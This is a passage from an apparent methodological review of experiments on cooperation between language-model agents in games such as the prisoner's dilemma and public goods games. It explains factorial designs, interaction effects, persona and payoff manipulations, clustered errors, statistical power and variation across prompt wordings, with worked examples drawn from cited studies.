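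Each of the 21 checkpoints in *Coopshift* comes from a single training run, and the five seeds per setting vary only the games. The rise from 54% to 89% in the Zephyr lineage is therefore well measured for the two released models, but repeating the same DPO training might give a different figure. Comparing seven lineages helps, although they differ in training recipe as well as in run. Released checkpoints may also come from atypical runs. The developers of Tülu 3, whose SFT and DPO models form one of the lineages, tried several seeds and released the best-scoring SFT model, according to *Tulu 3* (2024).

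### Isolating safety training

The Tülu 3 developers also came close to isolating the effect of safety training on cooperation, but they did not test cooperation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B once on their full set of examples and once without the safety examples. Removing the safety examples lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, while none of the eleven other scores changed by more than 2 points.

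The copy without safety examples still scored higher on safety than the older Tülu 2 model, which scored 70.7. Some of its remaining training probably encouraged safe behaviour, since GPT-4o, a safety-trained model, wrote many of the other example answers. A cooperation study could reduce this problem by removing refusals and safety advice from the rest of the data in both versions. The copy also saw fewer examples in total, which a study could fix by replacing the safety examples with the same number of ordinary ones of similar length.

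Each version would need several training runs, which is feasible at this size because one run of supervised fine-tuning took six hours on 32 GPUs. Any later preference training would have to be the same for both versions and contain no safety examples, or it could restore what the researchers had removed. All copies would then play the same one-shot and repeated games in the same chat format, which avoids the layout problem of comparisons with base models.

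If the copies differed in safety scores and cooperation but matched on other skills, the researchers could attribute the difference in cooperation to the safety examples. The estimate would apply to safety training on examples of refusals and careful answers. Training on written principles or human preferences could affect cooperation differently.

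## Factorial experiments on personas, payoffs and other factors

Even a clean estimate of how safety examples affect cooperation would apply only to the persona, payoffs and memory length used in the test. Researchers have to vary such settings in combination to find out whether an effect depends on them. A factorial experiment runs combinations of settings for two or more factors, and a full factorial runs every combination.

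The alternative is to pick a standard set-up and change one thing at a time. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of agent groups with managers, mostly does this. Its standard set-up includes an elected manager, full communication and visible punishment. One experiment changes only the visibility of punishment, which shows how visibility matters among agents that can talk freely. Visibility might matter more among agents that cannot talk, but the study does not test this.

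### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a researcher crosses persona with reasoning and gets these cooperation rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperative" persona | 90% | 80% |
| "Selfish" persona | 70% | 20% |

A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the settings of the other factors.

- Persona (cooperative minus selfish) makes a difference of 20 points with reasoning off and 60 with it on, so its main effect is (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 points.
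- Reasoning (on minus off) changes cooperation by −10 points under the cooperative persona and −50 under the selfish one, so its main effect is −30 points.
- The interaction effect is 60 − 20 = 40 points. Starting from the reasoning effects gives the same answer, −10 − (−50) = 40. Some textbooks halve this figure.

A researcher who started in the top left cell and changed one factor at a time would find that the selfish persona lowers cooperation by 20 percentage points and reasoning lowers it by 10. If these effects added together, a selfish agent that reasons would cooperate 60% of the time, but the true rate is 20%.

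Crossing the factors also makes better use of the runs. With 40 runs in each of the four cells, the estimate of each main effect compares 80 runs with 80 others. If the researcher instead split the same 160 runs between a baseline and two conditions that each change one factor, each comparison would have about 53 runs on each side. Estimating the interaction takes more runs than estimating a main effect.

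A main effect of zero can hide two large effects:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperative" persona | 60% | 90% |
| "Selfish" persona | 60% | 30% |

Here reasoning raises cooperation by 30 points under the cooperative persona and lowers it by 30 under the other. This might happen if reasoning made agents follow their personas more closely. The interaction is 60 points, but the main effect of reasoning is zero because the two effects cancel when runs are split equally between personas. If three quarters of the runs had used the cooperative persona, the average effect of reasoning would have been +15 points.

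### Running only some of the combinations

Each two-setting factor doubles the number of combinations, so six such factors give 64. A fractional factorial design runs only a balanced selection of them. For example, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the training of small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two random seeds each.

The price is aliasing, which means that two effects share one estimate. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains the simplest case, three factors in four cells. Here it is with memory length added to the last example:

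| Persona | Reasoning | Memory | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | On | Long | 90% |
| Cooperative | Off | Short | 60% |
| Selfish | On | Short | 30% |
| Selfish | Off | Long | 60% |

The selection looks fair because each setting appears twice and each pair of settings once. But even if memory has no effect, the two long-memory cells average 75% and the two short-memory cells 45%, so the researcher would credit long memory with a 30-point rise that comes entirely from the interaction between persona and reasoning. More runs in the same four cells would not reveal the mistake.

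Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations makes it easier to separate the effects. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of an AI agent in eight of 16 combinations, chosen so that no main effect shares an estimate with a two-factor interaction, though two-factor interactions share estimates with one another. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a trial with six factors and 32 of 64 combinations, in which main effects and two-factor interactions share estimates only with higher-order interactions.

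According to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), researchers usually justify a fractional design by assuming that the aliased interactions are negligible. This assumption is risky in simulated social dilemmas, where several studies have found interactions larger than the main effects. Fractional designs are therefore better for screening many factors than for a final test.

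### Factors that can be assigned, and models

The researcher's program can assign a persona, a history or a set of payoffs to any run. Payoffs are especially convenient because a researcher can change the incentives by reordering the same numbers. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in four orders to produce four games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game.

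A researcher can choose a released model but cannot set its properties individually, so model identity is most useful as a grouping variable. The researcher assigns the same experimental conditions within each model and compares the results across models.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, varied three factors in a ten-player public goods game and tested every combination on three models. Zero, one or two of the players were bots that always contributed everything. Agents saw either everyone's contributions or only the average, and were told in the prompt that the game would last either exactly ten rounds or an indefinite number. They ran each of the 36 combinations of factors and model three times at temperature 0, so the repeated runs may be nearly identical.

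In Hu and colleagues' regression, which uses DeepSeek-V3 as the reference model, contributions without bots fell by about 3 percentage points of wealth per round. One bot almost cancelled the decline and two reversed it. When contributions were public and there were two bots, GPT-4.1 gave more, relative to what it expected from others, than the separate effects would predict (a three-way interaction). They call GPT-4.1 the most capable of the models, but a comparison of three models from three developers cannot show that capability explains the difference.

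### Personas and the size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's incentives unchanged, so in theory it should not affect play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same model. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10.

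The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They crossed these factors with five languages, four pairings of the personas "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish", and five models. They ran ten games per combination, for a total of 10,000. A sixth model, reported separately, added 2,000. The study cost less than $160, so the researchers could afford a full factorial design.

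Cooperation varied with the scale in every model. The gap between the least and most cooperative scale was 8 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 in Grok 4.20. Across the five main models, the interaction between model and scale accounted for 17.9% of the variance between cells, three times as much as the main effect of scale. Without Grok, the main effect was no longer significant.

The persona effects are stranger. The table gives cooperation under the "cooperative" persona minus cooperation under the "selfish" one, in percentage points.

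| Model | No penalty above 1 (two scales) | Some penalties above 1 (eight scales) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +57.7 | +68.0 |

At the two smallest scales, all five main models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the sixth model, did not, so the reversal does not extend to every Gemini model. Han and colleagues excluded Flash-Lite from the main analysis because Google had marked that version as a preview.

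Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is a real case of a main effect that hides two opposite ones. The published figures imply these cooperation rates:

| | No penalty above 1 | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "You are cooperative" | 51.5% | 86.5% |
| "You are selfish" | 97.1% | 64.1% |
| Average | 74.3% | 75.3% |

Larger penalties raised cooperation by 35 points under one persona and lowered it by 33 under the other, so the average across the two personas changed by only one point.

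The overall persona effect also depends on the choice of scales. For Claude, it is about +12 points over the whole grid, but only because eight of the ten scales have penalties above 1. It would be about −1 point if small and large penalties had equal weight.

The experiment has no condition without a persona, so it cannot show whether, at small penalties, the "selfish" persona raises cooperation or the "cooperative" persona lowers it. It also cannot isolate the effect of language, because the instructions change with the language. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but ask the agent to maximise a reward.

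### When two changes seem to work only together

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents (an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen) each make one choice about environmental policy. They crossed two factors, whether each agent had a persona describing its role's motives and whether the prompt included the full payoff table or left the agents to infer the incentives from a story. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured an outcome in which all four agents chose the environmentally harmful action.

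With personas, all four models almost never reached that outcome, even when they were shown the payoff table. Removing the personas without showing the payoffs did not produce it either. When the researchers removed the personas and showed the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached it 65–90% of the time, while Llama and Mistral still did not. Changing one factor at a time would have suggested that neither factor affected the Qwen models.

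The interaction is clear for the group outcome but may not exist in individual choices, because the outcome requires all four agents to choose harm. Suppose each agent independently makes the harmful choice with probability 0.1 with neither change, 0.5 with either one and 0.9 with both. Each change then adds 0.4 to an agent's probability, whether or not the other is present, so the individual choices show no interaction. But the chance that all four choose harm is the fourth power of these probabilities, or about 0%, 6% and 66%, which looks like a strong interaction. A single activist that campaigns also blocks the outcome, whatever the other three do. The rate of harmful choices in each role would show where the interaction arises.

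The comparison between personas and no personas also doesn't isolate the effect of personas. Agents without a persona kept their role's name, and their prompt told them to act strategically. That instruction may account for part of the change.

### Repetition and competition between groups

One theory of human cooperation holds that repeated interaction and intergroup rivalry together sustain cooperation much better than either does alone. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea with six agents in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, running five tournaments per condition for each model.

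| Model | Repetition only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke asked whether cooperation was higher with both than with either alone, and it was in Qwen3 and Phi-4. But "super-additive" strictly means that the interaction is positive, and the interaction equals

both − repetition only − competition only + neither.

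They did not run the "neither" condition. For Phi-4 the interaction is positive regardless, because 43 − 21 − 13 is already +9 and a cooperation rate cannot be negative. For Qwen3 it is positive only if agents with neither cooperate more than 13% of the time, and for Cogito only if they cooperate more than 54% of the time.

A larger problem is that the conditions differ in ways their names don't suggest. Matches in the "competition only" tournaments could also last several rounds, so those tournaments included repetition too. The goal in the prompt was the highest personal score in one condition, the highest group score in another, and both in the third. Only the combined condition had matches between teammates, which made up 6 of its 15 matches.

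According to Tonini and Galke, most of the extra cooperation came from those matches. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn their group 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent that aims to raise its group's score therefore does better by cooperating with a teammate, whatever the teammate does, and no longer faces a dilemma. This could explain the rise in cooperation without any synergy between repetition and rivalry. A cleaner experiment would keep the opponents and the stated goal fixed, and vary only the length of matches and whether groups compete.

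### Telling a model that it is playing itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, crossed instructions with the supposed identity of the opponent. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game in which each received 10 points per round and got back 0.8 of every point it contributed. The prompt told each model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. It also described the opponent as "another AI agent" or called it by the model's own name, although the opponent was always a different model. The study ran 100 games for each combination.

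The table shows how much more a model contributed per round when the prompt named the model itself as its opponent, averaged over the opponent's three instructions. The second experiment repeated the first with changed prompts.

| Model | First experiment: collective / neutral / selfish | Second experiment: collective / neutral / selfish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 / +0.9 / +2.1 | −0.6 / −0.4 / −0.4 |
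| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 / +0.4 / +3.4 | −0.9 / −0.1 / 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 / +0.3 / −0.4 | +0.4 / +0.1 / −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 / −0.3 / +3.4 | −0.3 / −0.3 / −0.1 |

In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave less to a supposed copy under the collective instruction and more under the selfish one. Averaged over the three instructions, the effect on GPT-4o was only +0.3 points.

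Llama 4, which Long and Teplica treat as an exception, may have been responding to the contributions of its opponent, Qwen3. Naming lowered Llama's contributions by 1.6 points when Qwen3 had the collective instruction and raised them by 2.3 when Qwen3 had the selfish one. Qwen3's own contributions moved in the same direction in both cases.

Long and Teplica describe the second experiment's effects as slightly less pronounced, but the averages suggest that the interaction mostly disappeared. In GPT-4o, the difference between the selfish and collective instructions shrank from 4.2 points to 0.2. Between the experiments, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and stopped asking for reasoning before each move. Any of these three changes could be responsible, and crossing them would have let the researchers tell which one mattered.

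In a third experiment, each model actually played copies of itself, in groups of four with 50 games per condition. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more per round when it was told that it was playing copies of itself.

### Reputation, strategy and emotion

de Melo and colleagues, whose comparison of model generations found no general fall in cooperation, used a design with 18 cells. They crossed the scripted partner's reputation (positive, unknown or negative), its strategy (generous or extortionate) and the emotions on its face (cooperative, neutral or competitive). The agents learned the reputation before play and saw a picture of the face after each round. Each older model had 39 runs per cell and each reasoning model had 10.

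All three factors had main effects in the older generation. Cooperation was 58.5% with partners of good reputation and 33.4% with partners of bad reputation. It was 54.6% with partners who showed cooperative faces and 43.6% with those who showed competitive faces. These averages include human players from an earlier experiment. Among the reasoning models, reputation still made a difference of about 20 percentage points, but emotion had no significant main effect.

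Emotion still affected the reasoning models' choices. In the last round with a generous partner, Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more when the partner had shown cooperative emotions.

Sample size also matters when comparing the generations. Partial eta squared measures effect size as the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors' contributions. For emotion, it was 0.012 in Claude 3.5 and 0.009 in Claude 4.6. Both effects were tiny, but Claude 3.5 had almost four times as many runs.

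The design also gave the agents unequal exposure to the emotions. The cooperative partner showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the agent, and the competitive partner did the reverse. After the agent defected, both showed the same face, either angry or neutral. An agent therefore saw a difference between the two partners only after it cooperated. The reasoning models rarely cooperated with extortionate partners, so they had few chances to respond to that difference.

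### What a persona prompt manipulates

Researchers use the word "persona" for different treatments. Han and colleagues' persona is one adjective, while Long and Teplica's instructions state a goal. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 characters, such as an unemployed man in debt, each with a name, an age and a life story. These characters differ in many ways at once. Each character played only one 15-round game per model and temperature setting, so chance could explain much of any single result. Two of the four models, phi4 and Ministral 3, cooperated throughout most games whatever the character.

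Even a single adjective could work in several ways:

- As a disposition, it gives the agent aims, which the agent then pursues in light of the payoffs.
- As an instruction, it tells the model which option to choose.
- As a cue, it suggests what the researcher hopes or expects to see.

All three predict that "selfish" agents defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so that game cannot distinguish them. In a harmony game, where cooperating always yields the higher payoff, an agent with selfish aims should cooperate, whereas a model that takes "selfish" as an order to defect should still defect.

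To test whether a persona acts as a cue to what the researchers want, an experiment could cross the persona with a statement that the researchers expect agents to cooperate, expect them to defect, or have no expectation. If the persona works mainly as a cue, its effect should shrink when the prompt states the expectation outright. Another condition could apply the persona's adjective to someone who is not in the game, e.g., "The previous participant was selfish." A change in behaviour would mean that the word can affect play even when it doesn't describe the agent.

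*NetworkGames* (2025) checked its agents' assigned personalities with separate questions before the games began. This confirmed that the persona changed the model's answers, but such questions don't distinguish a model that has taken on the personality from one that is following an instruction or a cue.

A model can misinterpret the word that describes its persona. Across all payoff scales, Qwen3-235B cooperated 7% of the time as a "cooperative" agent and 80% as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is the interrogation story, since a cooperative suspect might be one who cooperates with the police. They suggest removing the story or the persona while keeping the payoffs. A researcher could also write "You are cooperative towards the other player", or ask the model in a separate conversation which option a cooperative person would choose. If Qwen named the defecting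 option, its reversed behaviour would mean that it had followed the persona but misinterpreted the word.

Two further controls would help in any of these studies. A condition without a persona shows which of two personas changes behaviour, and a neutral persona of the same length shows how much adding any description changes it. The effect may still depend on the particular version of the text, as Ye and colleagues found when they changed only a persona's layout. To check for this, Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested seven versions of their personas, varying the wording, the strength of the role and how explicitly the text put payoffs first.

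## Sampling variance, interactions and statistical power

Each factor added to an experiment spreads the runs over more cells, leaving fewer in each. The number of runs a study needs depends on the size of the effect, how much results vary by chance, and how widely the researcher wants the conclusion to apply.

### Five sources of variation

| Source | What changes | How to measure its influence |
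|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The move a model draws from the same prompt | Repeat whole runs |
| Early moves | The course a game takes after its opening rounds | Repeat whole runs |
| Wording | The text that expresses the same instructions | Write several versions |
| Opponent | The partner's strategy or model | Use several opponents |
| Model | The agent's own weights | Test several models |

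A claim has to generalise over every source of variation it does not name. "This prompt makes GPT-4o defect against this script" concerns one wording, one opponent and one model, so repeated runs are enough to test it. "Asking GPT-4o to reason makes it defect" also covers other wordings and opponents. A claim about language models in general covers other models too, and a few models are a small sample. Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only.

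*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation from token sampling. Suppose an agent's move depends on one token, and the agent cooperates 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the rates become 100% and 0%, and the difference between wordings grows from 20 points to 100. Some randomness can also remain at temperature 0. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that its models' output could depend on which other prompts the computer processed in the same batch, even when the software always chose the most likely token.

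Miller recommends reading the model's probabilities directly when the answer is a single token. If a model gives the cooperative option a probability of 0.6, its expected cooperation rate is 60%, and sampling can't measure that rate more precisely. This works for a one-shot game in which the model only gives its answer, but not when it reasons in writing first, because the probability then depends on the particular reasoning it wrote.

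Early moves matter because later ones build on them. In the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o-mini agents shared a fishery, and their overfishing in the first harvest was enough to make the stock collapse. Repeated runs show how often such outcomes occur, but only if the opening moves differ between runs. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) had groups of 16 agents search a grid for high payoffs. Over 480 games, 7,677 of the 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the grid, so nearly all the games opened the same way.

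### Why decisions within a run are not independent

Agents in a repeated game respond to each other, so their choices tend to become alike. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, agents told to be selfish settled into matching choices soon after the first round. After that, each additional round adds very little information.

The design effect measures the loss. If each run contains *m* decisions and any two decisions in a run have correlation *ρ*, then

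design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

and dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information. Take 100 pairs of agents that make 20 decisions each, with a correlation of 0.8 within pairs. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, so the 2,000 decisions carry the information of about 123 independent ones. Doubling the length of every game raises this only to 124. However long the games last, 100 pairs can never be worth more than 100/0.8 = 125 independent decisions, whereas doubling the number of pairs doubles the information.

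Real data can come close to this example. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a follow-up to the work of Ye and colleagues, changing the format of a persona reduced cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents by 75.2 percentage points. The researchers treated each of the 30 runs per condition as one observation and got a 95% confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3. Treating the 600 decisions in each condition as independent would have given an interval of about 71.7 to 78.7, nearly four times too narrow. The ratio of the widths implies a design effect of roughly 14.

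Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication. The simplest remedy is to compare the cooperation rates of whole runs, as Ye and colleagues do. An alternative is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for tests in which several questions share a passage of text. For *n* scores *s* grouped into clusters, with mean *s̄*, it equals

√[SE² + (1/*n*²) × (sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* in the same cluster)],

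where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If two decisions in a run tend to lie on the same side of the mean, their product is positive and the standard error grows. The formula doesn't assume that every pair of decisions is equally correlated, as the design effect does. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. In a simulation the cluster is the whole run, including every agent in it, because agents who play each other are not independent either.

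### How many runs an effect takes

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring an effect that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For two cooperation rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with one outcome per run, each condition then needs about

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

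runs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% significance level, and 0.84, from the 80% power. Telling 50% from 60% takes 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 runs per condition. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number.

Longer games add little statistical power when decisions within a run are strongly correlated. If each run's cooperation rate is calculated over 20 decisions with a correlation of 0.8 between them, the variance between runs is 16.2/20 = 81% of what it would be with one decision per run. The study would need about 312 runs per condition instead of 385, but each run would require 20 decisions instead of one.

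Interactions take many more runs. Suppose a researcher divides *N* runs equally among the four cells of a two-by-two design, with cooperation near 50% throughout. The estimate of a main effect compares one half of the runs with the other and has a standard error of 1/√*N*. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half of the runs, and its standard error is 2/√*N*. This leads to the following totals:

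- A main effect of 10 points takes about 784 runs.
- An interaction of 10 points takes about 3,136.
- An interaction of 5 points takes about 12,500.

Interactions may well be small. If reasoning lowers cooperation by 10 points under one persona and by 5 under another, its main effect is 7.5 points and the interaction is 5 points. Detecting the main effect takes about 1,400 runs, and detecting the interaction takes nine times as many.

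Turning the calculation around gives the smallest effect that a design of a given size can detect with 80% power, in percentage points. (The figures for 10 runs are only rough, because the formula relies on larger samples.)

| Runs per cell | Difference between two cells | Main effect, two-by-two | Interaction, two-by-two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 44 | 89 |
| 30 | 36 | 26 | 51 |
| 100 | 20 | 14 | 28 |
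| 196 | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| 784 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

Studies of simulated agents typically use 3 to 100 runs per cell, which is enough to detect the largest effects in this field, such as GPT-4o's 63-point drop with 15 reasoning steps, but not modest ones. *The Energy Society* (2026), which studies cooperation among agents that must earn energy to survive, used five seeds per setting and acknowledges that this is too few to establish strong significance for every difference.

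A study with too few runs also exaggerates the effects it does detect. With 30 runs in each of two conditions and cooperation near 50%, an observed difference must be at least about 25 percentage points to reach significance. If the true difference is 10 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least two and a half times the true value. A researcher who plans the next study around such an estimate will again use too few runs.

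Some recent simulation studies report power. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares 30 runs of a simulated forum with 30 periods of a real one, and calculates that it had 80% power at a 1% significance level only for differences of 0.91 standard deviations or more. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) used 16 matched configurations because the weakest of its three effects was about 0.90 standard deviations. Sixteen is enough if that estimate is right, but an effect half as large would need about four times as many configurations.

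Pairing reduces the number of runs needed without changing the research question. Miller advises giving two models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. In a cooperation study, the treated and untreated agents would face the same opponents, wordings and payoffs. The variance of the estimated effect then falls by twice the covariance between the two sets of results, divided by the number of pairs. If the two sets have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated effect. Runs that share random draws can also be paired.

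### Interactions in points and in odds

Researchers often infer an interaction from two separate tests, one significant and one not. In the grid-search experiment, agents' payoffs barely depended on the average distance between agents in the network (slope −0.41, P = 0.62). When the researchers told the agents to start at random positions, longer distances lowered payoffs significantly (slope −1.37, P = 0.003). They concluded that the shared starting point had partly hidden the network's effect. But the P-values imply standard errors of about 0.82 and 0.46, so the slopes differ by 0.96 with a standard error of about 0.94, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The explanation is plausible, but a test of the interaction would not have confirmed it.

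Even a precisely measured interaction can change direction with the scale. Suppose a treatment raises cooperation from 50% to 80% in one model and from 90% to 98% in another:

| | Before | After | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 80% | +30 | 1 to 4 (× 4) |
| Model B | 90% | 98% | +8 | 9 to 49 (× 5.4) |

The treatment has a larger effect on model A in percentage points but a larger effect on model B in odds (the cooperation rate divided by the defection rate). Both statements are correct, so more data would not settle which model responds more.

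When Liu and colleagues gave a Gemma-3-12B agent a longer memory, its cooperation fell by 33.5 points with a short-memory partner and by 28.5 points with a long-memory one. Its odds of cooperating, however, fell by a factor of 4.9 with the short-memory partner and 5.8 with the long-memory one. Whether a partner's longer memory strengthens the effect of the agent's own therefore depends on the scale, and either answer is defensible.

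Percentage points are the natural scale when each cooperative act has the same value, as in a public goods game where every contribution adds the same amount to the group's earnings. However, a model that already cooperates 90% of the time cannot gain more than 10 points. Odds avoid this ceiling but make small changes near 0% or 100% look large. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds, so a researcher who relies on its interaction term has chosen that scale, perhaps without meaning to. A researcher can choose the scale before seeing the results and publish the rates in all four cells, so that readers can calculate the interaction on the other scale.

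An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect will appear on any scale where more cooperation gets a higher score. For example, in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, larger penalties raised cooperation under the "cooperative" persona and lowered it under the "selfish" one.

### Outcomes with two peaks

Repeated games often end near full cooperation or full defection. If both agents retaliate, one early defection can lead to mutual defection for the rest of the game, while a run without an early defection stays cooperative. An average cooperation rate of 40% may then mean that agents cooperated almost throughout in 40% of runs and hardly at all in the rest. A treatment could also leave the average at 50% while changing the outcome from about 50% cooperation in every run to full cooperation in half the runs and almost none in the other half.

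Three runs are too few to describe a distribution with more than one peak. If 40% of runs cooperate and 60% collapse, there is a 28% chance that all three repeats end the same way and show only one peak. If a peak contains a fifth of the runs, three repeats will miss it about half the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The three repeats per cell in *The Memory Curse* can therefore reveal a large trend across many history lengths, but they provide little information about any single cell.

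Plotting every run is the easiest way to reveal two peaks. The researcher can then use a definition of collapse fixed in advance to report the share of runs that collapsed, along with the cooperation rates among those runs and among the rest. Each run adds only one yes-or-no outcome to the share that collapsed, so detecting a 10-point difference in that share between conditions takes hundreds of runs.

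Time limits can also distort results. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) measures how long groups of agents sustain a shared resource, with 10 runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. Some groups collapsed early, while groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the limit. Averaging survival times counts those groups as if they had collapsed in round 50, which understates how long they would have lasted.

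The usual confidence interval assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when there are only a few runs and their outcomes cluster around two values. The bootstrap avoids that assumption. The researcher draws runs at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these results form the interval. The researcher has to draw whole runs, because drawing individual decisions would treat decisions from the same run as independent.

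But the bootstrap can only resample existing runs. If all three repeats ended in cooperation, every new sample shows 100% cooperation and the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated yes-or-no data with 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. Both the bell-curve and the bootstrap intervals were too narrow when there were few observations. Even with 100 observations, the 95% bell-curve intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

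Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for percentages. For an agent that cooperated in every run, the 95% Wilson interval extends down to 44% with three runs, 72% with ten and 89% with thirty. This advice partly conflicts with that of Miller, who relies on bell-curve methods and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases. Miller had in mind tests with many questions, often thousands. Most cooperation studies have far fewer runs, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning applies to them.

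Statistical tools for small samples are still incomplete. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a program that picks suitable methods for small tests of AI systems. Many cooperation studies need to compare two unpaired groups and analyze repeated runs, but evalstats does not yet recommend intervals for unpaired comparisons, and its developers have not yet reported validating its methods for repeated runs.

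### Wordings and opponents as samples

Repeating runs does not help with variation between wordings. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much each source contributes. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 answers to each. These are the shares of the variance:

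| Source | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

Only four of the prompts were minor rewordings. Others gave the model an example or a creative persona, so the 36% isn't due to wording alone. The shares also differ greatly between two measures of the same answers, so a cooperation study would have to estimate its own shares.

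Haase and colleagues warn against the "fixed-effect fallacy", which is to treat a few sampled items as if they were the only ones of interest. A researcher who tests one wording 400 times knows the effect for that wording very precisely, and knows almost nothing about how it would change with another. A mixed model can take this into account. It estimates the treatment as a fixed effect, the quantity of interest, and treats the wordings as random effects, a sample from all the wordings the researcher might have used:

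cooperation in a run = average + treatment effect + shift due to the wording + change in the treatment effect due to the wording + variation between runs.

The fourth term is the important one here. Some wordings may produce more cooperation in both conditions, which cancels out when the conditions share the same wordings. But if the treatment works better under some wordings than others, the estimated effect depends on which ones the researcher happened to write. With *W* wordings and *K* runs per wording in each condition, the standard error of the average effect is

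√[(*ω*² + 2*σ*²/*K*) / *W*],

where *ω* is the standard deviation of the treatment effect across wordings and *σ* the standard deviation between runs. This has the same structure as the formula for several training runs of one model. Suppose *ω* is 15 percentage points, *σ* is 50 points and the budget is 400 runs per condition:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 400 runs | 15.4 points |
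| 10 wordings, 40 runs each | 5.9 points |
| 40 wordings, 10 runs each | 4.3 points |

A model without the fourth term would give about 3.5 points for all three designs. With only a few wordings, the estimate of *ω* is unreliable. Lin suggests at least 20 groups for a stable estimate when the groups are models, and a similar number of wordings would be prudent.

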